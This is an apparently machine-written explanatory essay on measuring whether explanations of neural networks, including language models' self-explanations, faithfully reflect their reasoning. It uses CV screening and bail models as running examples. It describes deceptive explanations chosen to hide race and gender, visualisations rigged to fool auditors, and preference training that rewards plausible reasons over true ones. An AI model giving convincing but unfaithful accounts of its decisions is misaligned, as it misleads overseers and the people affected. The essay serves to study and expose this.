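# Measuring the Faithfulness of Neural Network Explanations

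## What faithfulness is, and why reading an explanation cannot establish it

A neural network is a program trained by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that result. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to describe what such programs do in terms people can understand. These descriptions are called explanations, and an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network did to reach its output. Researchers have proposed many ways to produce explanations, but they have had far more trouble showing that any of them is faithful.

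A model (a trained network) that screens CVs takes a job posting and a candidate's CV as input and outputs a decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models in this role, with the entire output being one word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no". Suppose the output for one applicant is "no", and an explanation tool highlights the words in her CV that supposedly drove the rejection. The words are "two years' experience", and the post asks for five. Her CV also has the line "captain, women's chess club". The recruiter finds the highlighted words sensible and moves on, but may be wrong to do so. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, described an experimental Amazon system that gave applicants one to five stars. According to Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, that system marked down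 CVs containing the word "women's", including those of women's chess club captains.

Marked words are one category of explanation among several, and each category involves a different kind of claim about the model. A feature attribution gives every word in the CV a score for its importance to the output. A rationale picks out a subset of the words as the basis of the output, without scoring them. A counterfactual explanation is a changed CV that supposedly turns the "no" into a "yes", for instance the same CV with five years' experience. If the screener is a language model, it can also write its own reasons after the answer (a self-explanation) or write out reasoning before it (a chain of thought). Researchers can also try to describe the network's internal parts and what each contributes.

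### True of the model, convincing, true of the world

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. If the screener based its decision on the word "women's", then the explanation "two years' experience" is plausible but unfaithful. If the tool had marked the font name in the file header, and the model had really depended on it, the explanation would be faithful but implausible.

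Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning may be worse off than one who has no explanation. They also point to a method likely to produce such explanations, which is to train a second component to write reasons, using reasons written by people as the training examples. The resulting explanations will sound right, but nothing in the procedure makes them reflect how the model reached its prediction.

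Correctness about the world is a third property that is easy to confuse with faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition in which Camburu warns that a sound argument for the right answer need not describe how the model reached it. A faithful explanation can also describe reasoning that is wrong about the world. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a finding that an automated hiring system rejected applicants for a clerk's post if they did not mention floor-buffing. An explanation that reports this is faithful, even though it would be absurd to conclude that floor-buffing makes a good clerk.

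*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) turns this into a general argument. Let *f* be the real phenomenon, *h\** the model trained to predict it, and *g\** = *E*(*h\**) the explanation that a method *E* produces from the model. Reliability compares the outputs of *h\** with the outcomes of *f*. Faithfulness compares *g\** with *h\**. Neither comparison involves the causes and mechanisms inside *f*, so neither score, nor any combination of the two, can certify a claim about them.

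Their easiest case is a set of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell left from right on the film. The heat maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the output much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. But the markers mattered only because positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. In a harder case, a false clue, such as how patients lie for the image, accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test. A model that uses posture then gives the same predictions on all available data as a model that uses pathology, and more data of the same sort will never distinguish them. In the hardest case, there is no false clue, and two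 models predict the phenomenon perfectly on every input, one by the phenomenon's own mechanism and the other by a different one. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations, and a scientist who has only their perfect scores cannot tell which model uses the phenomenon's own mechanism.

Oh and Jin grant that a modeller can build known causes into the network, so that a faithful explanation must describe them, but the knowledge then came from the modeller. A faithful explanation of a reliable model can offer only a hypothesis about the world, which has to be tested against other evidence. This argument is hard to dispute because it is nearly a matter of definition, and Oh and Jin present it as a clarification. It doesn't affect most of the CV case, because an applicant or an auditor usually wants to know about the model itself, and so needs a faithful report of the model's reason even if that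 reason is foolish.

### Why inspection fails

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because the reader would have to know that reasoning already. Anyone who knew it would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to test a tool against.

Researchers have nonetheless often treated human annotations as an answer key. They ask people to mark the words that justify the right decision, then score how well the tool's words overlap with the human ones. A common score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the tool's words that the people also marked and *R* is the share of the people's words that the tool found. Suppose recruiters mark "two years' experience" in the rejected CV. An explanation that marks the same three words gets an F1 of 1, and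 one that marks only "women's" gets 0. If the model in fact rejected her because of "women's", the score ranks the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a score based on overlap with human-marked words relies on human knowledge that is independent of the model. This flaw stays hidden while the model uses the same words people would. It shows when the model has learned something odd, which is when an explanation is most needed. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation should work for wrong outputs as well as right ones, whereas people mark reasons for what the model should have done. There is now little dispute that such overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset for detecting hate speech, reports it under plausibility and tests faithfulness separately,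 and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also classifies it as plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision and have not asked to be persuaded of it.

Checking whether people work better with explanations also cannot establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

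Explanations in fluent prose are no easier to check by reading. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, received the same CV twice with only the name and pronoun changed. It accepted one candidate and rejected the other, and gave plausible-sounding reasons both times. A reader who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect a problem. Since this is a single pair chosen as an illustration, we cannot tell from it how often this happens, or rule out chance variation between the two runs. It does show that an explanation can look fine when something outside its text is wrong.

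### Two older grounds for trust

If reading an explanation cannot show that it is faithful, trust has to rest on how the explanation was produced. Madsen and colleagues sort the field into two camps. The post-hoc camp trains a model without considering explanation, then applies an explanation method to the trained model. A typical method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input word, on the idea that a word is important if a small change in it changes the output a lot. The intrinsic camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and builds the explanation into the model's architecture. Decision trees and linear regression are the classic examples of such models.

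Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for the intrinsic side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. Similarly, a stand-in for the CV screener could reproduce nearly all its decisions from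 the applicant's sex, even if the screener itself used the names of clubs and colleges.

COMPAS needs more than 130 factors to predict rearrest. Rudin's alternative predicts it equally well with a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, and the list itself explains each prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Rudin would forbid black boxes in decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy.

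The claim that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" seems too strong. It holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement about one decision, such as that this CV would have passed without the word "women's", claims much less and could be exactly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) objects on different grounds, that interpretable models also simplify the world, and that science works well with simplifications as long as people know where they depart from the truth. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to find out where the explanation departs from the model, which brings back the problem of measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to lose some information. They would replace the verdict "faithful or not" with degrees of faithfulness, so that one could call a method faithful enough for a certain task or kind of input.

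Madsen and colleagues criticise both post-hoc and intrinsic methods. They say post-hoc methods are repeatedly proposed in one paper and debunked in a later one, and that without a guarantee of faithfulness, nobody could recognise a faithful method if one did appear. Intrinsic methods tend to fall short because usually only part of the model has the interpretable design. They cite networks that answer a question by running a readable program such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number", in which each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". In his doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) reports that the faithfulness of both kinds of explanation depends by default on the model and the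 task, so a good result on one screener does not carry over to the next.

### The dispute over attention

The field has debated this most fully using the example of attention weights. In these models, a recurrent network processes a text word by word and produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ for each position *t*. An attention layer gives each position a weight *α*ₜ, with the weights summing to 1, and the output depends on the weighted sum Σ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ. It is natural to colour each word by its weight and present the picture as an explanation of the output.

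In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things that should hold if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. First, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, such as the derivative or the effect of leaving a word out. The agreement was mostly weak. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and the derivative measure was 0.37, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, and on a set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. Second, different weights should give different outputs, but often they did not. In one negative review, the original weights fell on "waste", and Jain and Wallace found substitute weights that fell on "was" and left the output at 0.01. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few words decide the answer and changing the weights did change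 the output. Jain and Wallace also concede that the other importance measures are not a ground truth.

The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network and searched for substitutes separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Besides, a second possible explanation does not make the first one false; attention might supply *an* explanation without supplying the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the weights with equal ones and found that on two news datasets performance hardly fell (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could not decide anything. They retrained models with different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. Then they trained whole adversary models to copy the original's outputs while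 attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights could not usually stray as far as in the text-by-text search. Finally they handed each set of weights to a simpler model that sees every word in isolation, and measured how well it did:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
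| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help on every dataset, and the adversary's weights do badly on all but one, so attention is not arbitrary. But while the test shows that the original weights pick out words that are informative for the task, it does not establish that the original model's output depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not claim that it does. They say the successful adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful explanation, and that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations.

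Madsen and colleagues explain that the picture is wrong because the recurrent network mixes the words together before the model uses the weights to combine the *h*ₜ. A large weight at the position of "experience" may therefore concern information that came from "women's". Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, since a simpler network that does not mix the words gave a correlation of about 0.65 on the same film reviews. The same caution applies to more recent models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why language models use words they have been told to avoid, found nearly the same attention to the forbidden word when the model failed (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). It calls attention weights "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

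Both sides in this dispute ran sensible experiments but could not settle it because they had not agreed on what would count as faithful. Madsen and colleagues want to agree on that first, with a definition that is specific, measurable, and applicable to every method within an explanation category. Their reason is that people defend new methods with new arguments for faithfulness, and flaws in unfamiliar arguments are hard to spot. Attention weights, derivatives and leave-one-out scores all rank the words of the same CV, so the same test should apply to all three. A counterfactual CV is a different kind of explanation and needs its own test. Madsen and colleagues offer this approach as a sound start, without proving that a good definition exists for each category. They apply the same standard to the intrinsic camp, writing that a company that picks an interpretable model deserves praise as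 long as it also measures the faithfulness of the explanations.

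## How convincing explanations mislead people

Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which colour each pixel by its supposed importance to the output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "junco", a kind of bird, and the map highlights the bird's outline while the background stays dark. The outline might appear just because there is a bird in the photograph, but most people would conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

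### Heat maps that do not depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to tell these possibilities apart without knowing the correct map. A network stores everything it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so scrambling the weights must change any map of what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers computed a heat map for an image, replaced the weights closest to the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They worked back to the input in 17 stages, until no trained weights remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They compared the maps by eye and with several numerical measures, one of which ranks the pixels of each map by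 score and correlates the two rankings. In another version of the test, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

The simplest method, which scores each pixel by the derivative of the output, passed because its maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using derivatives at the last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes derivatives but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

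Two other popular methods gave mixed results. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative, and integrated gradients does much the same with derivatives collected along a path from a blank image to the real one. Once the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the maps remained similar if one ignored the scores' signs, and a viewer could still make out the bird. This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values. If the background pixels of a handwritten digit are zero, the product is zero there too, so the map traces the digit no matter what the network computes.

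Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of a set of training images, so that a network could only memorise the labels. The network reached over 95% accuracy on those images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a picture of a zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. They also tried an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. People tend to think of an object's outline as the relevant part of a photograph, so a method that traces outlines will satisfy them whatever the network does.

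Later research supports part of this and disputes another part. In the image tests of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the derivatives unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends guided backpropagation, using images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. The method highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. So the original verdict depends partly on the images. In a photograph with one large object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both cover the object. The test can still rule out a method for the kind of image someone wants to use it on, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

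### Pictures of what a unit detects

A feature visualisation explains part of a network rather than a single output. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise one unit's activation. If feathers appear, the reader concludes that the unit detects feathers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make these pictures mislead an auditor who relies on them. They added components that have almost no effect on photographs but control the unit's activation when the network processes a synthetic image. The visualisations could then show anything the owner chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

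Such tampering is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The visualisations scored close to 0 over the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. The test covered only one network, and only its output units, because the correct description of those units is known in advance. We therefore can't be sure that the result carries over to other units or networks.

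Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that no refinement of visualisation can make it reliable for a network if we know nothing else about that network. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation for an image *x*. At best, visualisation reveals the maximum *M* and minimum *m* of *f*, and the images that produce them. A reader who predicts the midpoint, (*M* + *m*)/2, for every new image will never be wrong by more than (*M* − *m*)/2. The paper proves that no other way of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with identical visualisations for which the prediction is wrong by at least (*M* − *m*)/2 on some image. The same holds for much simpler functions, even convex ones.

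This is a worst-case result and does not show that the units of real networks behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network and object only to using them as confirmation.

### A respectable reason in place of the real one

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how misleading explanations affect the people who read them. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted the model to use prior jail terms and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and court dates. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. They also generated three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules. 41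 of the students then saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's decisions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
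| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap is very large, and the students' reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared. The instructions even included a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

An explanation can leave out race and still match the outputs of a model that uses it, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme case in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. The model outputs 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0, but according to the explanation it outputs 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0. The explanation gets every output right but uses the wrong feature. ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have made the opposite error by including race when COMPAS did not use it. A score that only compares outputs cannot detect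 either error.

The remaining six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one that separated defendants by race. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the harm came partly from seeing a single explanation that someone else had picked.

The law students who saw a misleading explanation had no way to spot the problem, but the 11 data scientists tested in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) did. Each had a model that predicts income from census data and one of two widely used explanation tools. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, and the tool's charts showed a spike at 38. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One of the others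 wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some admitted that they trusted a tool they didn't fully understand because it was popular.

In this case the charts were accurate about the model, and the readers explained away what they saw. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and gave some of them nonsensical charts, with feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw correct charts, these people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable or the model as less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready.

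The choice of tool made some difference. One tool displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read the model directly. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for an opaque model's prediction among the features. People using the additive model read the charts more accurately than those using SHAP, and were more sceptical when the charts made no sense. This supports the case for intrinsically interpretable models, though it concerns comprehension rather than faithfulness.

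### Advice that comes with reasons

Explanations also affect whether people follow a model's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies in which 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from a model on every item. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, some explanations were words highlighted by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input.

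On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting the answer. The highlighting made no measurable difference to overall accuracy, but it changed which items people got right. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The same thing happened on the logic questions, for which the researchers had shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and written their own arguments for the wrong ones. People were therefore accepting the network's answers because of arguments that had played no part in producing them.

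Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, and in each one the model was more accurate than the people it advised. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the model alone would have been right 87% of the time. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the model's answer in an extra share *d* of cases, and that in those cases the model is right with frequency *a* and the people with frequency *h*. Their accuracy then changes by *d*(*a* − *h*), which is a gain whenever the model is more accurate in those cases, even if the explanation is empty. The improvements in the earlier studies are real, but any text or picture that made people defer more could have produced them.

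Some of the evidence in favour of explanations is stronger. On the book reviews, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less. They also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those items, as intended, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. Explanations seem more likely to reduce over-reliance when people can check the answer themselves or also see the case against it.

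Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model. They had 1,192 Americans each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was deliberately wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation that Danry and colleagues had selected for quality. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did, and were more persuasive than honest explanations. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, but participants overall gave less credence to explanations whose reasons did not support the conclusion.

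The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations needs some caution because one of the study's own examples is mislabeled. It counts the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items contain similar mistakes, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct. The result about false headlines doesn't depend on the trivia items. But all these explanations were about the world rather than a model's reasoning, so the study bears on faithfulness only by analogy. By that analogy, a fluent false reason could leave the rejected applicant more convinced than a bare "no" would.

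### Showing people a faithfulness score

An obvious remedy is to measure faithfulness and tell people the result. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who looked at heat maps for butterfly photographs and chest X-rays. Each map came with a score between 0 and 1, which participants had been told measured how well the explanation matched the model. The researchers had drawn the maps by hand and made up the scores, so a map could highlight the right part of the lung and have a score of 0.05, or highlight the wrong part and have 0.95. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The doctors were the experts on X-rays. For one butterfly task, the researchers taught only the students how to tell the butterflies apart, and for the other they taught both groups.

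Among people who knew the task, maps that highlighted the right region raised ratings by 0.95 to 1.81 points, a statistically significant difference in all eight comparisons. The faithfulness score made no significant difference to their ratings in any of eight comparisons. Referring to that score, one doctor wrote that a heat map matching what they knew was "more important than any F value stats".

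Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. This seems too strong, since the faithfulness score had a significant effect on laypeople in only one of four comparisons, and in neither of the two with X-rays. The significance threshold is also unclear, because the paper prints it as 0.0001 but derives it as 0.05/36, which is about 0.0014. Three of the eight results for experts, and the only one for laypeople, pass the looser threshold but not the stricter one. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the score on experts. It also doesn't show whether anyone can notice an unfaithful explanation unaided, because everyone was given the score. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that printing a low score beside a sensible-looking heat map will stop an expert from trusting the map, so it may be safer to withhold the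 map.

### Who chooses the explanation

The explanations people see are often chosen for how convincing they are. Adebayo and colleagues say that visual appeal has often guided the design of heat maps. According to Han and colleagues, the papers that introduced integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, another popular method, supported them with maps that looked cleaner than those of rival methods. Bansal and colleagues chose LIME for their experiment because human judges had ranked its highlights highest when it was combined with their network. These choices are understandable, but they favour methods that people like.

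Language models go through a similar selection during training. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Suppose the CV screener is such a model, and a rater compares two explanations of the same rejection. One is that the applicant has two years' experience and the post requires five; the other is that her CV contains the word "women's". The rater cannot see the computation that led to the rejection, so the rating can depend only on the explanation's content and how well it fits the CV, not on whether it is true of the model. Training on these ratings therefore rewards plausible explanations, and rewards faithful ones only when they are also plausible. If the model did use the word "women's", the rater would probably still prefer the explanation about experience. This kind of training doesn't necessarily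 make explanations less faithful, because the true reason is often also the sensible one, but the ratings would not reveal it if it did.

The company that runs the screener may also prefer some explanations to others. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) describes several motives. A true explanation can reveal how a valuable system works. An insurer can profit from health information that the law forbids it to use, and then has to keep it out of the explanations. Online shops explain their recommendations to sell more, which works whether or not the explanations are true. In an experiment with 200 people, Schneider and colleagues found that altered explanations of a text classifier could mislead participants.

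A company could sometimes mislead people without altering anything. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model had at least three explanations that matched 97% or more of its decisions. A company worried about a discrimination suit could compute all three and publish the one that mentions jail terms and missed court dates but leaves out race and gender. If it could also choose the measure, it could advertise that explanation's 98.2% agreement with the model as evidence of faithfulness.

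Outsiders can sometimes catch an omission like this. Schneider and colleagues prove that it is detectable when two inputs get different decisions but differ only in a feature that the explanations treat as irrelevant. An auditor could submit the same CV twice, once with "women's chess club" and once with "men's chess club". If only one version gets a phone screen, and neither explanation gives that word any importance, the explanations have left something out. Schneider and colleagues also trained classifiers that recognised altered explanations more than 80% of the time, given enough knowledge of the subject matter. Some deceptions can't be detected from decisions and explanations alone, such as when a system consistently swaps two labels and gives a matching explanation each time. The paired-CV test also requires access to the screener, which an auditor may have, but a rejected applicant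 usually has only one decision and one explanation.

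## What a measurable definition has to fix

The general definition of faithfulness leaves open several choices that anyone who wants a score has to make first, and the same explanation can score well or badly depending on those choices. For example, an auditor might test an explanation by submitting the same CV to the model twice, once with "women's chess club" and once with "men's chess club". She has then read the explanation as implying that the word "women's" made no difference, chosen the CV with "men's" as the comparison, and decided that a single changed output counts against the explanation.

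Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put these decisions into a common form. Let *x* be the CV and *s*(*x*) a number for how strongly the model supports the output in question, such as the probability it gives to "no". A faithfulness measure then has three parts. A distribution *ν* determines which comparisons *ω* the tester makes, and each comparison supplies another input *x′*. An assessment rule *ℓ* turns the model's two scores, *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x′*), into a mark for the explanation. An aggregation rule *A* combines the marks into one number:

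Faith(*e*) = *A*[*ℓ*(*ω*; *s*)], with *ω* drawn from *ν*,

where a larger value means that the explanation *e* is more faithful.

### What the explanation claims

The same explanation of the same model can look right or wrong depending on how we interpret its scores. Suppose the screener gives "no" a probability of 0.9, and a feature attribution gives the word "women's" a score of 0.5. If the score means that the "no" depends on the word, a tester can check it by deleting the word. The probability falls to 0.6, so the explanation looks right. If the score means that the word is enough for a "no" by itself, the tester deletes everything else instead. The probability falls to 0.2, so the explanation looks wrong. If the score is a forecast of how far the probability falls without the word, it is too high, because the probability fell by only 0.3.

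Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers cannot escape this by being more careful. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a set of highlighted words or a list of scores does not make one on its own. Sometimes the tester can supply the claim by asking for a specific kind of explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes asking a language model for the words without which nobody could determine a paragraph's sentiment, then redacting those words and checking whether the model can still classify the paragraph. Because the request matches the test, the list was wrong if the model still succeeds, provided it understands what a redaction is. A tool that colours words in a CV has received no such request, so the same result would not show that it had coloured the wrong words.

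People who agree that the scores describe effects can still disagree about how much of the effect the scores should get right. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) proposes two definitions for feature attributions. The qualitative definition requires a score to have the right sign, positive if the feature raises the output and negative if it lowers it. The quantitative definition also requires the right size. The paper proves that, for smooth classifiers of continuous data, every method that meets the qualitative definition gives the same signs as the derivative of the output, so adopting that definition largely determines which method will be judged best.

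### Which comparisons bear on the claim

Deleting "women's" from "captain, women's chess club" leaves "captain, chess club". Replacing the word with "men's" gives "captain, men's chess club", and deleting the whole line removes the hobby. An applicant who suspects discrimination cares most about the version with "men's", while a developer who wants to know whether the screener uses hobbies at all would delete the line. The screener's output could easily change in one of these cases and not the other.

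A definition also has to fix the population of inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, imagine a classifier that names the habitat in a photograph, with "contains a zebra" as the explanation for "savannah". Their measure of sufficiency is the probability that another photograph with a zebra, drawn from those the system receives in practice, also gets "savannah". The score therefore depends on where the system is used. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that someone explaining an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, for the same screener, "under five years' experience" could score nearly 1 as the explanation of a "no" among applicants for senior posts and much lower among applicants for junior ones.

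Their other measure, consistency, checks whether inputs that receive the same explanation also get the same output. They prove that SHAP, the credit-dividing tool, is perfectly consistent. Its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. But a tool that always gave the whole sum to the first word of the CV would be perfectly consistent too. Consistency shows only that one could recover the output from the explanation, a much weaker claim than most people would read into a SHAP chart.

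Shanklin and colleagues add the condition that the tester may choose comparisons using the input, the explanation and reference information fixed beforehand, but not the model's scores. They impose this to keep the three parts of a measure separate, but it also prevents the obvious form of cheating, trying many comparisons and reporting only the favorable ones.

### How to combine the results

Suppose a tester deletes "women's" from 100 rejected CVs, and the probability of "no" falls by 0.5 on 60 of them and stays the same on the other 40. An attribution that gives the word 0.3 every time is right on average but wrong about every CV. It would get a perfect score if the definition averaged the signed errors, but not if it averaged the squared errors. Correlation doesn't detect errors of scale. Scores that are all ten times too large still correlate perfectly with the true effects, which matters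 only to someone who wants the sizes of the effects as well as their order.

Even a plain average requires a choice of scale, such as log-odds or probability. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, consider a model of loan defaults whose outputs are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a default probability *p*. To see what the model does without one feature, they average over the values the feature could take. Suppose the log-odds would be 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05. Both methods are valid, but the attributions built on them can differ.

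A score also needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance *ξ*, if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within *ξ*. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. A claim of faithfulness then applies only to the stated interventions and tolerance, but a second tester can check it.

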